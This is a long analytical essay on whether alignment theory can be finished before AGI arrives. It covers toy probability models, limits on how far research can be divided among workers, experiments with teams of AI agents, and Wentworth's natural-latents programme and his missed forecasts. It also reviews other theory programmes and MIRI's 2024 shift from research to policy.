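P(S before A) = e^(−am) · s / (s + a)

With m = 15 and a = 20%, the first factor is e^(−3), or 5%, so P falls from 20% to about 1%. Even if researchers solved everything as soon as the minimum had passed, P would be only 5%.

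Speeding up theory after the minimum wait therefore raises P very little. A fivefold speed-up, which raised P from 20% to 56% in the original model, now raises it from 1% to 3%. Halving the minimum wait raises it to between 4% and 5%. Halving the rate at which AI arrives raises it to 7%, because AI is then less likely to arrive during the wait and less likely to arrive before theory is finished afterwards. This is the strongest version of the argument that people who believe theory needs serial time should put most of their effort into slowing AI down.

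These figures are very sensitive to the inputs, and a 20% yearly chance makes a 15-year wait look almost hopeless. At the slower rate implied by the median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll, a 15-year minimum cuts P from 39% to 12%. P also depends on when the 15 years began. If they began when MIRI turned to mathematics in early 2013, only a little over one year remains, and P is about 16% even with AI arriving at 20% a year. This assumes that one of the older approaches is on the right track. If the approach that works is a newcomer's, as Soares's account of the field suggests it might be, its 15 years began much later.

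It is also not known whether theory needs a minimum amount of serial time. A reader of the stacking essay asked whether anybody had tried to estimate what share of alignment research is serial, and a forum moderator wanted historians to check whether the distinction between serial and parallel work fits how important discoveries were made. Neither request seems to have led to a measurement.

Someone who gives even odds to a 15-year minimum and to no minimum should average 1% and 20% to get about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the possibility that there is no minimum. One commenter concluded that if Soares is right we are probably doomed, so it makes sense to bet on the worlds where he is wrong and ordinary experimental progress can work. This seems a reasonable way to choose research, but it is not an argument against slowing AI, which raises P in both cases.

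### Dividing work as a technology

The argument so far assumes that the minimum serial time is fixed. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, has proposed treating it as something that technology can change. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) is about research in general, and AI research in particular, but the idea also applies to alignment.

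Trammell argues that a country that doubles all its factories and workers can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of ideas. Adding researchers speeds up progress only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Standard economic models of research allow for diminishing returns to extra people but still imply that a big enough team could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

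He therefore says that the useful amount of research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current "parallelization technology" can absorb. Examples of such technology would be a simulator that let the engineers test many changes to the factory at once, or better software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

In Soares's toy model, at most forty people can usefully work at once. Breaking each 25-year piece into five independent five-year pieces would raise that limit to 200 people and finish the whole job in five years. In alignment theory, the most likely way to do this is formalisation, since many mathematicians can work at once on a precisely stated question, and AI systems can now prove many of the theorems that follow. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay similarly argued that enormous numbers of engineers could work in parallel once somebody had invented the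 framework. But Soares thinks inventing the framework is the serial part. Trammell sees the same difficulty in general, because raising the limit is itself a research problem that only a limited number of people can usefully work on at once.

The ceiling applies to AI developers too. Once AI systems can do AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether this feedback loop causes explosive progress depends partly on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of an explosion stand. If it falls behind them but still improves faster than the technology they are working on, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly than that technology, progress may speed up without accelerating indefinitely. In the last two cases,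 the ceiling would delay A, the arrival date, giving alignment researchers more time.

Capabilities research also has limits on how far it can be divided, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that it divides much more easily than alignment research. Training a large model involves long chains of computation in which each step waits for the one before, and buying more chips allows more chains without shortening any of them. A million AIs doing research would also need a million tasks that don't duplicate one another. They would have an advantage over people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, though he doesn't think it would remove the limit. Copies of the same model also tend to share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one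 Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AIs may be too alike to explore different ideas, which is nearly the reverse of Soares's complaint that human alignment researchers are too different to combine their efforts.

### What experiments with AI agents show

Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how much research can be done in parallel. He proposed giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Another approach would use the record of past improvements to such a model. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, but those that help only in combination probably had to be found one after another.

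Experiments along these lines have begun, and they show returns that diminish quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), twenty agents working separately got between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about a hundred got, depending on the task. Agents that worked in teams kept improving for longer. From ten agents to twenty, each extra agent added about twice as much to the score when the agents were in teams. The best arrangement for a hundred agents was somewhere between a hundred individuals and one big team. These results support Trammell's view that organisation can raise the ceiling, and they are some evidence that stacking can be engineered, at least among agents.

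Research-like work was harder to divide. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but did no better on the fourth, which was to improve how a small chatbot learns. Even where the extra agents helped, progress usually flattened out, and letting them communicate didn't prevent this. The proposed remedy was to make a team forget its working sessions from time to time. On one task, a team that did so finished 15% ahead of agents that worked separately. This may be a small version of Soares's new generation, which has to come to the problem fresh, though an AI team can replace a generation in minutes.

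*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports something close to the minimum in the worked model. It compared one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total compute. The shorter attempts did better only when each was long enough to make real progress, and that length varied a lot between tests.

The formula in *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a softer limit. It predicts how well a group of N AI research agents will do after time t. Performance rises with g, where

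g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

and α, β and γ are constants fitted to data. There is no strict minimum here, because enough agents can make up for any shortage of time. But they do so very inefficiently. If a shorter deadline halves the factor for time, the factor for agents has to double, which means squaring βN + 1. With β set to 1 for illustration, a group of 10 would have to become a group of 120. The researchers chose a formula in which unlimited agents always reach a perfect score, so a good fit over the range they tested can't rule out a strict minimum.

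A computer can score every attempt at these tasks, so picking the best of a hundred is easy. Alignment theory has no such score, so someone would have to judge each of a hundred rival definitions of an agent. The results therefore probably overstate how well parallel work would go in alignment theory.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to research as a whole. If a share f of a job is serial and N workers divide the rest, the job gets done 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N) times as fast. The speed-up never exceeds 1/f, however large N is. If 10% of scientific work is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before, then unlimited AI labour for the other 90% makes science at most ten times faster, and a century of progress still takes at least ten years. In Soares's model the longest chain is 25 years out of 1,000 person-years, or 2.5%, so the work can go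 at most 40 times as fast as it would with a single worker. Both the 10% and Soares's figures are assumptions.

The paper attributes the limit to the logical structure of discovery, not to any weakness of AI, and concludes that adding agents can't compress the chain of insights. That is true, but Amdahl's law doesn't rule out speeding it up with faster agents. The steps of a proof have to come in order, yet a mind that thinks ten times as fast gets through them in a tenth of the time. Grace made a similar argument in 2013 about better-equipped researchers. If AI could do the conceptual work at that speed, a 25-year piece of work would take two and a half years, but if it could do only the supporting work, the piece would still take most of the 25.

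## 2021 to 2026: programmes outside MIRI and their own schedules

Models with invented numbers can only show how much a minimum of serial time would matter if there were one. Researchers' forecasts about their own work are a better test of whether there is one, because some of the forecast dates have now passed. The most useful forecasts come from successor programmes, which are theoretical alignment programmes led from outside MIRI.

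John Wentworth, who works with David Lorell, has written about his plan for alignment near the end of every year since 2021. In the first post, he gave the plan a better than even chance of working before AGI arrived. His median forecast for AGI was 10 to 15 years, which he called a gut estimate.

The first step of Wentworth's plan is to clear up the field's basic confusions about agents and their concepts. By 2023 the second step was to look through a trained AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, then write that concept into whatever part of the AI holds its goal. Both steps need a theory of what a concept is and of when two minds share one. Wentworth works mainly on that theory because he thinks most other plans would get stuck without it. De Blanc's agent, whose goal is about temperature and whose new physics may not mention atoms, is stuck for the same reason.

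### Natural latents

Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas, in which each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision only doubled the uncertainty, an error of one part in a trillion would become as large as the velocity after 40 collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. An observer who starts with any uncertainty therefore soon loses every detail except the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which stay fixed. Wentworth points out that a superintelligence or an alien would end up with the same summary as a person, because the summary depends on the gas and not on how their minds work.

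A natural latent is a summary of this kind that meets two conditions. It must be redundant, so that an observer could recover it from any one of several parts of the system. It must also account for all the dependence between the parts, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.

Suppose the parts are two snapshots of an insulated box of gas, taken an hour apart. A complete list of the molecules' positions and velocities in the first snapshot would account for the dependence between them, but nobody could recover that list from the second. Either snapshot easily shows that the box contains gas, but knowing this doesn't account for the dependence, because a hot gas in the first still means a hot gas in the second. Energy, particle number and volume together account for the dependence and can be recovered from either snapshot.

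The two conditions force observers to agree. Call the parts X and Y. Say that one observer has a summary M that accounts for all the dependence between X and Y, and another has a summary R that can be computed from X alone or from Y alone. Given M, nothing computed from X carries any information about anything computed from Y. But R can be computed from each of them, so given M, it carries no information about itself. That is possible only if M has already fixed it. In symbols, where H is the remaining uncertainty and I is shared information,

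H(R | M) ≤ I(X; Y | M) = 0

So M determines R. If both observers' summaries meet both conditions, each summary determines the other, and the observers have the same concept in different notation. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do. If M leaves 0.01 bits of dependence between X and Y, it leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about R.

This tolerance for approximation was the main advance of 2023. Wentworth's earlier mathematics required infinite systems, handled approximation badly, and worked only for models drawn as causal graphs. Wentworth reported that natural latents have none of these limitations and work with any probabilistic model. They did not yet cover concepts that involve no uncertainty, such as those of pure mathematics.

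In 2025 he called natural latents the first core mathematical piece of the future theory, and listed what was still missing on the side of the physical world:

- Almost every technical diagram, from circuits to dependency charts, consists of boxes joined by lines. Nobody has proved that this form is general enough for all high-level descriptions, or found out what is if it isn't.
- The framework specifies which information a description has to carry, but has much less to offer on how to represent it.
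- It might show that temperature and volume belong in a law about gases, but not that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure.
- There is no efficient way to go back down from the summary to a realistic small patch of the system, because that requires a realistic boundary for the patch, which nobody knows how to generate either.

The other half of the theory is about minds, and Wentworth thinks it is much further from done. It would explain how structure in the world ends up represented inside a trained network, ideally without researchers knowing beforehand what the structure is. They could then look inside networks to learn which concepts are natural. He named several mathematical tools that might help but thought none of them addressed the core of the problem. In 2023 he had hoped the two halves would combine in a "grand theorem" about which structures inside a trained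 system match which structures outside it.

### Five years of forecasts

| Post | Time to AGI | Time to a solution | What had been achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Median of 10 to 15 years | Better than even odds of being in time; privately, 8 years | Early theorems on which information survives over long distances |
| 2022 | No new forecast | Privately, 7 more years | A proof of the general form of abstractions in one class of models, not yet written up; no efficient algorithms |
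| 2023 | No new forecast | No date | Natural latents |
| 2024 | About 10 years, or 2 to 3 | No date; needs to go 3 to 4 times faster to be on track | Extensions of natural latents; a failed image editor |
| 2025 | No forecast | No date | Further work on natural latents; a search for the next step |

In 2022 Wentworth published his private estimate from a year earlier. His gut feeling had been eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for getting the theory to work in practice, though he expected the two to overlap. That would put the concepts at about the end of 2024 and the solution at the end of 2029, a few years before AGI. If AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year and a median arrival time of 12.5 years, there is a 64% chance that it takes more than eight. His public odds of a little over one half therefore allowed for some delay, but not much.

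Wentworth's two forecasts were easy to confuse. A 2023 episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth*, advertised his view as being that people could align AI in 10 to 15 years. That range was originally his forecast for the arrival of AGI, so it was a deadline for the work, not an estimate of how long the work would take.

Wentworth's first milestone was to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds by the middle of 2022. At the end of that year he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple world of cells on a grid. He had also spent much of his time on conferences and on training new researchers. He still thought he was on course for eight years, with theory ahead of his expectations and practice slightly behind,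 but he noted that this combination can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality.

The next practical attempt went worse. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside an image-generating network and adjust them so that the picture would change in ways a person would find natural. They took the easiest route at every step, expecting to learn something even if the project failed. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth wrote that they got little useful feedback and now considered the project a major mistake. Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

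His annual reports make this look more like a reversal than it was. In 2022 he had written that a similar experiment on an image network "worked quite well". When a reader asked about the difference, he explained that the earlier network was a small one for handwritten digits and that both experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. The standard had risen from moving anything in any natural way to moving one person's head. He also said that getting from theory to practice had been about as hard as he expected. Without a fixed test, a reader of the posts can't tell whether the theory is getting closer to being useful.

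His forecast about other people's work also failed. In 2021 he expected alignment to become a mature field within about five years, with agreed questions and tools, and much of his optimism depended on this. By 2022 he thought this had begun, and that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all reached roughly the same problem from different directions. He gave 40% odds that within one or two years most of the field would be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on this. He said the chance of a good outcome was definitely below 50%, and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves.

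Wentworth estimated that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. If "on track" meant finishing in the ten years that he thought AGI might take, their current pace implied 30 to 40 years. If AGI has a median arrival time of ten years and a constant yearly chance of arriving, the chance that it has not arrived is 50% after ten years and 9% after 35. Their chance of finishing before AGI therefore depended heavily on becoming more productive. Wentworth thought this was plausible, because he estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. That is more than the doubling that Soares thought good partners and support could bring, and it is some evidence that a well-matched pair can shorten serial work.

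The ten years applied only if excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown, which was his best guess. In that case he also expected another AI winter, a slump in interest and investment, within a year or so, but none came. In his other scenario, AI would be able to improve itself across the board in two to three years, between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. He had written in 2023 that he would change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, the time he would allow for putting something together from whatever theory existed. If the faster scenario is right, that point had passed by the middle of 2026.

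Wentworth's 2025 post gives no new forecast. A reader asked for one and suggested that about five years seemed plausible. In the post, Wentworth describes the work as "wide open, very exploratory" and says that he and Lorell don't yet know what the next step will look like. By that description they missed the three-year target for the core concepts, although the eight-year target isn't due until 2029. They still planned to concentrate on foundations until very late, partly because Wentworth thinks human understanding limits how much work people can usefully hand to AI.

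### Is the pace slow, or the target wrong?

Another reader commented under the 2025 post that progress looked slow for people who had said a year earlier that they needed to move three to four times faster. The reader, who had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, thought the method was at fault, citing Francis Bacon's criticism that Aristotle's followers jumped from a few examples to the most general principles instead of working up gradually through intermediate ones. The reader also thought natural latents seemed to lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", and asked for concrete evidence that the theory would help to point an AI at a goal.

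A second reader went further and doubted that there is a single theory to find. He or she suggested that asking for the formula for good concepts might be like asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. This reader guessed that some 10,000 people in history had added at least as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and that most of the work remained. The first reader thought this unfair to Wentworth, whom he ranked third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment.

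The discussion that followed was mostly among other readers, and nobody settled the point about pace. If the second reader is right, two people have no chance of finishing, however productive they are. But thousands of people could make thousands of separate contributions at once, so the work would be more parallel than Soares supposed, and a larger field would help more.

Two further objections are about whether the plan would work even if the theory were complete. The concepts in the gas example depend only on the gas, but concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI with a different kind of mind might not share them. The plan also assumes that an AI keeps its goal somewhere researchers can rewrite it. One critic thought that a mind's values are spread all over it, so changing them precisely would be about as hard as writing a new mind. Another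 reader replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, which suggests that the machinery for planning can serve any goal. The critic accepted that this was true of ten minutes of thought, but not of decades. The critic argued that someone alone on an island for 50 years with a maths problem would keep asking why they were working on it, and that a mind unable to ask such questions probably couldn't solve the problem either. After a few hours of trying to find a way round this, the critic was slightly more optimistic.

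### Three other programmes

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme, which she set out in 2018, tries to prove that a learning agent will do well, even in worlds too complicated for it to model. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic for an agent smaller than its world. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second coin in a long row shows heads and leave the other coins open. The agent considers every probability distribution that fits the hypothesis and chooses the action with the best worst case. It would bet on heads for the second coin, because it can't lose, but refuse an even bet on the first, because in the worst case it is certain to lose.

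Kosoy and Appel have proved limits on how much such agents can lose while they learn. This addresses part of the problem of Emmy, the agent that is smaller than its world, but it is still far from a guarantee that an AI has learned what people want.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, studies how to estimate the probability of rare AI failures. Testing an AI on a million inputs will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens on one input in a billion, and proving that it never happens may be infeasible. ARC is looking for heuristic arguments, which estimate such a probability from the structure of the network. Researchers first presume that quantities in the network are independent, then correct the estimate whenever someone points out a dependence between them.

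Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with a chance of about 1/ln n. Treating the primality of n and n + 2 as independent gives an estimate of about 6,200 pairs below a million. But if n is odd then so is n + 2, and correcting for this and similar dependencies raises the estimate to about 8,200. The true number is 8,169.

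In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called for a general method that would do this for any calculation. They described properties it should have but did not find one. In 2024 ARC researchers tested ways to estimate the chances of very rare outputs from small language models. An approach based on the network's internal structure did better than plain sampling, but a more sophisticated form of sampling did better still. ARC has since adopted a more precise goal, to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computing.

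Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, works on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory relates what a network learns to how freely its parameters can vary without increasing its error. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and its error is x² + y². If the tolerated error falls by a factor of 100, the area of acceptable settings also shrinks by a factor of 100. If the error is just x², and y can take any value in a fixed range, the area shrinks by only a factor of 10. The theory describes how fast the area shrinks with a number λ, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In effect, λ is half the number of parameters that matter.

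For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average error per example. Say a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.09 and λ = 30. The learner prefers the simple one until it has seen about 20,000 examples and then switches. In 2024 Timaeus researchers and colleagues used estimates of λ to divide the training of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, into distinct stages, some of which coincided with visible changes in what the models could do.

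Wentworth thinks this theory or something like it is probably necessary for his own programme. A commenter on his 2025 post disagreed, arguing that a Bayesian learner in effect compares every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves in small steps from wherever it starts. If a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until all of them are in place, training would take time on the order of e^(1000c) to find it, where c is a constant. If training can build the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, the time is on the order of e^(50c). If c were 0.1, the first figure would have 44 digits and the second would be about 150. So a network could learn one solution but never learn another with the same L and λ. The commenter had not worked this out properly or tested it, and still thought the theory was a good starting point.

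In 2026 Timaeus researchers joined Resolution, originally called Sequent. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*, Sequent doubted that experiments at AI companies would give confidence in advance that training a superintelligence would go well.

Like MIRI, these programmes study how limited agents can reason about a larger world, but ARC and Timaeus work much more directly on trained networks. None of the three has tied its work to dates as closely as Wentworth has.

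Thane Ruthenis, an independent agent-foundations researcher, did set dates. A couple of years ago he wrote that he expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. He also set a deadline of 2030, which he called semi-arbitrary, for large numbers of mathematicians and engineers to have joined the work and made a breakthrough. In September 2025 he published an agenda, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, for building a model of the world that people can read and that has no goals of its own. He offered small payments to anyone who found flaws in the agenda.

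One critic replied that this seemed to need a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data. The critic could think of only two or three significant breakthroughs in agent foundations, among them logical induction and perhaps Kosoy's work, and asked whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis answered that he would explain his reasons for optimism privately. He also thinks that researchers shouldn't publish sketches of the most powerful methods, because other people could use them to build dangerous AI. That may be sensible, but outsiders then can't check whether he met his 2025 target. They also couldn't check MIRI's solution to the tiling problem, because it was unpublished.

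### What unfinished theory is worth

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that it was premature to dismiss mathematical work for lack of time. He was responding to Yudkowsky's view that timelines had become too short for agent foundations to matter much. Manheim accepted that such work was unlikely to make anyone safe within a few years but thought it deserved support anyway.

One of his reasons was that the deadline may be later than it looks. Forecasts of a few years assume that policy fails to slow AI down, and AGI itself may not be the deadline. Ordinary methods, regulation and human oversight might control roughly human-level systems for a decade or two, though they would probably fail for strongly superhuman ones. In the simplest model of the race, where solutions arrive at a rate of 5% a year and AI at 20%, a guaranteed extra decade would raise the chance of a solution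 in time from 20% to 51%. If superintelligence follows AGI within months, this part of his argument adds almost nothing.

He also thought that theory can help ordinary alignment work long before it is complete. Many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that theorists had identified years earlier, and theoretical arguments have influenced policy discussions, including at the leading AI companies. Finally, he didn't think the work took much money or talent away from other research. Experimental safety research was no longer badly short of money, and not everyone suited to the mathematics was equally suited to machine learning. A commenter added that mathematics is very cheap by comparison, since it doesn't need large computers.

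Wentworth has made a similar case for partial results. He compares alignment to building a mile-high tower in 1600. Engineers would have reached that height soonest by studying materials and how structures bear loads, rather than by building slightly taller towers. At the deadline, they would have used whatever they had learned to build the best tower they could. In alignment, he expects even a partial understanding of concepts to make it easier to interpret networks and to know which failures to look for.

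Partial results could easily be most of what theory contributes. Suppose ordinary methods alone have a 30% chance of working, and a complete theory, which would guarantee success, has a 1% chance of arriving in time, as in the model with a 15-year minimum. The possibility of a complete theory then adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success. If an unfinished theory raises ordinary methods' chance of working from 30% to 33%, it adds about 3 points, more than four times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could agree with the pessimists about P(S before A) and still want to fund the research.

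However, not all partial theory is equally useful. The influence that Manheim described came mostly from theorists naming a problem clearly, which is easier than solving it and happens early. Wentworth and Lorell's image editor was a direct attempt to use a partly finished theory, and it produced very little. Theory could also speed up AI. Manheim thought mathematical work was among the safety research least likely to do so, but a commenter who otherwise agreed with him had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable systems.

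The four main programmes have run for a combined total of about 21 years: eight for Kosoy's, five each for Wentworth's and ARC's, and three for Timaeus's. None has a finished theory, but as with MIRI's seven years, that is only mild evidence that the work is slow. Even if each programme had a 5% chance of finishing every year, there would be about a 34% chance of no success by now. Their results build on one another, as natural latents did on the cruder theory before them, but nobody knows how many more steps are needed. Wentworth's missed targets are more informative because he published them, and they suggest that theorists' gut estimates of their own speed are too optimistic, particularly about getting a theory to work in practice. Most other programmes have published no target dates that outsiders could check.

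## 2024 to 2026: MIRI concludes that time is too short, and others dispute it

By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main project. In January 2024 MIRI concluded that nobody else was likely to finish in time either. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the reasoning in a strategy update. MIRI now ranked policy and public communication above research.

MIRI's argument starts from the gap between what people know about aligning a smarter-than-human AI and what they would need to know. MIRI thought this gap was vast and that nobody, including MIRI, had closed much of it. It believed most alignment researchers either worked on topics that had little to do with the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away.

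The next premise is that AGI is probably near. MIRI thought AGI might well be only a few years away, and no longer thought it likely to be more than 30. In its autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was nine years. The mean was 14.6, partly because one person said 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

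MIRI's last premise was that policy was still very unlikely to save anyone but looked better than every other plan it knew of. Until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical way to stop the spread of dangerous AI than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement are so obvious. In 2023 its hope in a technical solution fell, while the public and politicians took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, for example, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

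These premises don't contribute equally. MIRI called success in time "very unlikely" without giving a number, so 5% is used here for illustration. The poll's median corresponds to a yearly chance of AGI of a bit under 8%. For a solution to have only a 5% chance of coming first, its yearly chance would have to be about 0.4%, an average wait of some 250 years. If no solution is possible for the first 15 years, a yearly chance of 1.5% after that gives the same result. Both rates are far below the 5% a year in the earlier examples, which gives a 39% chance of success in time, or 12% with the 15-year minimum.

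So a nine-year timeline to AGI doesn't lead to MIRI's conclusion by itself. MIRI is pessimistic mostly because it estimates that the field is moving very slowly. Its research record is barely enough evidence to tell progress of 5% a year from 1%, so the estimate must rest mainly on MIRI's judgement that people were working on the wrong things.

### Smarter researchers first

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than MIRI as an institution. The update notes that people at MIRI differ in how hopeful they are, and that these two think nobody should attempt technical alignment at humanity's current level of ability. They would first make people smarter, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to those smarter people. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that he no longer expected this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard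 work, because it can't tell real alignment research from bogus.

This changes the purpose of a delay. Someone who accepts only the institution's argument can hope that ordinary researchers would solve alignment given extra decades, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those decades would be mostly wasted unless somebody used them to produce better researchers. Soares had another reason to prefer enhancing people. Regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume ordinary AI work, whereas enhancement is much less risky and has a much clearer standard of success.

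Readers who discussed the update disagreed about how long enhancement would take. One thought that repeated embryo selection would take decades to generations, and saw no feasible way to get gene editing or uploading working within a few decades, because thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence and each has a tiny effect. Another replied that small effects add up, and that geneticists already knew enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in an adult would probably be much smaller.

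Even on the optimistic view, a child born from one of these embryos in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades after that. If the chance of AGI arriving is a bit under 8% a year, the chance that it does not arrive for 29 years is about 11%. Enhancement by this route therefore requires a longer delay to AI than almost any other plan. MIRI's leaders seem to accept this. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's update, a reader quoted the leading answer as worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop enhancement, uploading or something similar. The reader could see two reasons for putting all extra effort into the pause first, namely that uploading was out of reach on current timelines and that the last AI models built before a pause might help significantly.

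Uploading might be quicker than raising children, but commenters raised other objections. One pointed out that whoever owns the server would have absolute and unprecedented power over an uploaded person. Another argued that an upload that had lived through thousands of subjective years and been patched to perform better would itself be a superintelligence. It would have the tangled design of a human brain, and engineers could not easily add internal checks as they might in a system built from scratch.

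One commenter made the more modest suggestion of training people for longer. Students routinely spend five or six years on a bachelor's and a master's degree, and the commenter did not think anyone had tried an intensive alignment programme of similar length. Such a programme would be cheap compared with the other options, and its first graduates could start work within MIRI's nine-year median.

### A dissent, a book and a harder line

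Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the update. She agreed that a short push on policy could help, but thought that MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to work on questions that regulators would need answered, such as how to base safety standards on scientific measurements. She also thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could produce useful theoretical frameworks. She expected more to come from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

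Nearly three years later, no international agreement to halt AI exists, so her doubt about quick regulatory success looks justified, though that doesn't show her alternative would have achieved more. MIRI adopted part of that alternative. In its April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart announced a new team for technical research on governance. Thiergart had started the team with Peter Barnett, and it planned to grow to between five and eight people that year. Its tasks included finding weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies.

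In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated MIRI's main objective more bluntly than before, as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and said that nothing less would prevent disaster. In a December 2024 update, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international suspension of frontier AI research. MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, so it wasn't leaving research for lack of money, and it still supported some alignment work.

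Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser later that year, a staff member wrote that MIRI planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. The book and its publicity were therefore the best evidence donors had of whether MIRI could succeed outside research.

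### Replies to the 2024 update

Aysja, the commenter who thought people might solve alignment within ten years, cited the small number of people who had ever tried original approaches, but also argued that conceptual progress can look like nothing from outside. For years somebody seems to be "doing some weird thing over there", and then they explain it in a way that everyone understands. Aysja's examples were Einstein's and Newton's miraculous years and Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On this view a field may look hopeless until shortly before it succeeds, so aysja worried about the growing push toward policy and existing research agendas, and wanted more people to develop their own approaches from different starting assumptions.

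This is a good reason not to read much into a lack of visible progress, but a weaker reason to expect a solution soon. The *Origin* seemed like a sudden advance to readers in 1859, but Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838 and took 21 years to publish it. If somebody is at a similar stage with alignment now, the date of the solution depends on when they started, which outsiders can't see.

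Wei Dai objected to MIRI's confidence. He had argued since at least 2011 for making people smarter before attempting AI. In his view, MIRI disagreed at that time because it was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. Now he thought it was probably overconfident in the opposite direction. He doubted that anyone could be so sure this far in advance how hard the problem is, and MIRI's writings hadn't convinced him otherwise.

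He was still pessimistic himself. He gave about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment fails, and about the same chance of losing it some other way if alignment succeeds, which leaves about a 25% chance of a good outcome. He considered these risks more than enough to justify a pause, but worried that MIRI's campaign might damage the case for one. If MIRI rested its whole case on alignment being hard, and the next few years brought apparent progress, it would lose credibility whether or not the progress was real, and others calling for a pause could lose credibility by association.

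Wei Dai also pointed out that if, as Yudkowsky believes, this civilisation can't tell real alignment research from bogus research, policymakers can't tell whether he is right about how hard alignment is. Dai suggested giving them other reasons to slow down, such as that even well-aligned AI would give enormous power to people who may not be wise enough to use it.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, answered that MIRI says what it believes and should face consequences if its predictions are bad. He would rather argue openly against illusory progress, and admit that real progress would weaken the case for a shutdown, than rely on arguments that mattered less to MIRI's own thinking. His support for government intervention depended on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and he would be "much less gung-ho" without that premise.

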